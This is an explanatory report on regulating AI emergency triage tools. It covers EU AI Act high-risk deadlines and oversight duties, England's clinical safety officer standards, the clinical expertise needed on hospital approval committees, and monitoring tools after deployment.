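The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" alongside systems for dispatching ambulances and police. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples. Systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments and chatbots that triage people in a mental health crisis are high-risk, but software that only transcribes emergency calls is not.

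These examples cover tools that don't perform a clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that does may be a medical device, in which case a different part of the Act may apply. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* that a triage tool is high-risk under Annex I if it needs approval from an independent assessor as a medical device.

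The distinction affects the deadline because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | Duty to support AI literacy, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| **2 December 2027** | High-risk rules for triage tools under Annex III |
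| **2 August 2028** | High-risk rules for triage tools that are medical devices under Annex I |
| **2 August 2030** | Final date for older high-risk tools intended for public authorities |

A tool that makes a clinical assessment may therefore get eight months longer than one that only sorts the queue.

Tools already on the market before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers copies sold later. If a company lawfully sells its first copy in early 2027, a private hospital could install the unchanged tool in 2029, and neither would have to meet the high-risk rules. This gives the company a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would fix a known weakness. A committee buying such a tool can't assume that anyone has checked it against the Act.

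Once the rules apply, manufacturers must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The 2026 amendments did not change this wording, as the copy of the amended Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

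Article 26 doesn't require a clinical qualification or define "necessary competence", but someone who can't recognise undertriage seems unlikely to be competent to oversee an emergency triage tool. Non-clinical staff might also lack the authority. If a European advice line worked like NHS 111, its advisers could not choose a less urgent level than the software's, so the service would probably need clinicians to oversee the tool.

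The literacy duty is much weaker. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital that offers everyone a short online course might meet this duty and still have nobody competent to oversee its triage tool.

The rules for medical devices may change again. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would include AI requirements in the approval process for medical devices, instead of having a separate process under the AI Act. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act. Some of its members assess medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

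### England and the clinical safety officer

Of the three systems, only England's requires a named clinician. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards, which date from 2009 and were last updated in 2018. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. The officer oversees how the organisation identifies ways the software could harm patients, reduces those risks and documents the result.

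The NHS tells manufacturers of medical devices that they must complete DCB0129 where it applies, even if they have already followed ISO 14971, the international risk standard for devices.

The officer doesn't have to be trained in triage. In principle, a pharmacist could sign off the invented tool. They might notice the missing overdoses but not the danger of sending a patient down the corridor. A careful officer would ask a triage nurse, but the quality of the review depends on whether the officer realises they need to.

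Health organisations currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, although NHS England calls them mandatory. An organisation can therefore generally depart from a standard if it has good reason. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers for future versions of the standards.

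Those versions are now in preparation. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and clinical safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, though some participants are paid to do this work. They also said that the standards don't properly cover AI, that monitoring after a product goes live needs strengthening, and that nobody checks compliance well enough. Many wanted stricter rules for riskier products.

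A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. One problem for the revision is that suppliers now update their software often. An officer who spends a month assessing one version of a triage tool may find the hospital is already using the next.

### What clinical members add and what they may miss

The best argument for including clinicians on the committee is that only they can spot some of the faults in a vendor's file. A statistician can calculate the sensitivity correctly and still approve a test that counted a twisted testicle as not urgent. Clinicians outside hospital committees have raised similar objections, for example to the urgency level assigned to the asthma patient in the ChatGPT Health test.

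There is hardly any direct evidence about committees. A search found no study of how many tools a committee refused or changed because of a clinical member, and no survey of how many committees include a triage nurse. NHS England says its standards have identified and reduced clinical risks and that organisations have trained thousands of safety officers, but it doesn't say how many incidents they found or prevented.

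Researchers could give the same vendor file, with ten planted faults, to committees with and without a triage-trained clinician, and count how many each committee found. The planted faults should include statistical and legal ones too, because a committee that defers to its one clinician might check those less carefully.

Clinical members may also share assumptions that a patient or statistician would question. If a company trains its tool on triage levels that nurses chose, the tool may repeat the racial gap in undertriage that the Kaiser audit found, and nurses from the same hospital may see nothing unusual in the results. Clinicians also often disagree about what counts as harm, so one clinician's approval is much weaker evidence than a lay chair who can't question it may think.

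Hospitals often have a stake in the tools they approve, because they helped to build them or have already announced them. A doctor on the approval committee may have spent years developing the tool, or may report to the person who did. Clinical safety officers are in a similar position, because the manufacturer or hospital whose software they assess appoints them.

The membership rules for American research ethics boards offer a partial solution to the problem of loyalty to the institution. Each board must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other connection to the institution. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets such a rule for a hospital's AI committee, but a hospital could adopt one. A triage nurse from another hospital would bring clinical knowledge without loyalty to the hospital, though the committee would still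 need a local nurse to explain local services such as the minor injuries unit.

Nurses complain that "clinical member" often means a doctor. Goettl told Hagland that companies develop clinical tools without nurses' input and then give them to nurses, and that the tools sometimes don't solve a problem nurses have. He said that some AI companies employ a chief medical officer or other physicians but no nurses. He wants both a clinical informatics nurse and a nurse with expertise in the relevant clinical area involved, because the informatics specialist may not have that expertise. For a redesign of the emergency department, he said, "you should have an ER triage nurse involved."

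Goettl speaks for a nursing organisation and gave no figures, so the interview doesn't show how often hospitals leave nurses out. His point about triage is still good, because nurses do most of it. Under the EU's rules, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. But a hospital could inform its nurses after signing the contract, too late for their objections to affect the purchase.

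### Monitoring after approval

A tool may behave differently a year after a committee approves it, because the company updates it, the patients change or the nurses start using it differently. Under Article 26, a hospital using a high-risk system must monitor it. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the tool. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

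Statistics alone can be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose the department sees about 60 critically ill patients a month and the tool normally undertriages three of them (5%), but an update doubles that to six. Because the monthly number varies by chance, the committee has to decide how many misses should trigger an investigation.

| Investigate after | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of noticing the doubled rate in a given month |
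|---|---|---|
| **7 misses in a month** | About 3% of months | About 39% |
| **5 misses in a month** | About 18% of months | About 71% |

With a trigger of seven, the committee would take about two and a half months on average to notice, and the update would have caused about eight extra misses by then. With a trigger of five, it would usually notice sooner but would investigate about two false alarms a year. A clinician has to decide what counts as a miss before a statistician can draw up this table.

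A triage nurse might notice a fault in a new version of the tool within a day, for instance if it puts every wheezing patient at level 3. This helps only if the nurse knows whom to tell and that person can switch the tool off on a Saturday night, without waiting for the next committee meeting. An embedded clinician with that authority could act well before the fault appeared in the monthly figures.

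Clinicians also have to interpret monitoring figures, which people without clinical training can collect. If nurses overrode 12% of recommendations in January and 4% in June, the tool may have improved or the nurses may have stopped checking it. To find out, triage-trained clinicians could assign levels to a random sample of June's patients without seeing the tool's answers. If they disagreed with the accepted levels about as often as nurses overrode the tool in January, the nurses had probably become less critical of its recommendations.

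The committee needs old records for such comparisons. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that deleted them after six months couldn't compare this winter's flu season with the last one. The Commission must publish guidance on manufacturers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Hospitals that already use triage tools will have to decide before then what to record and who should review it.
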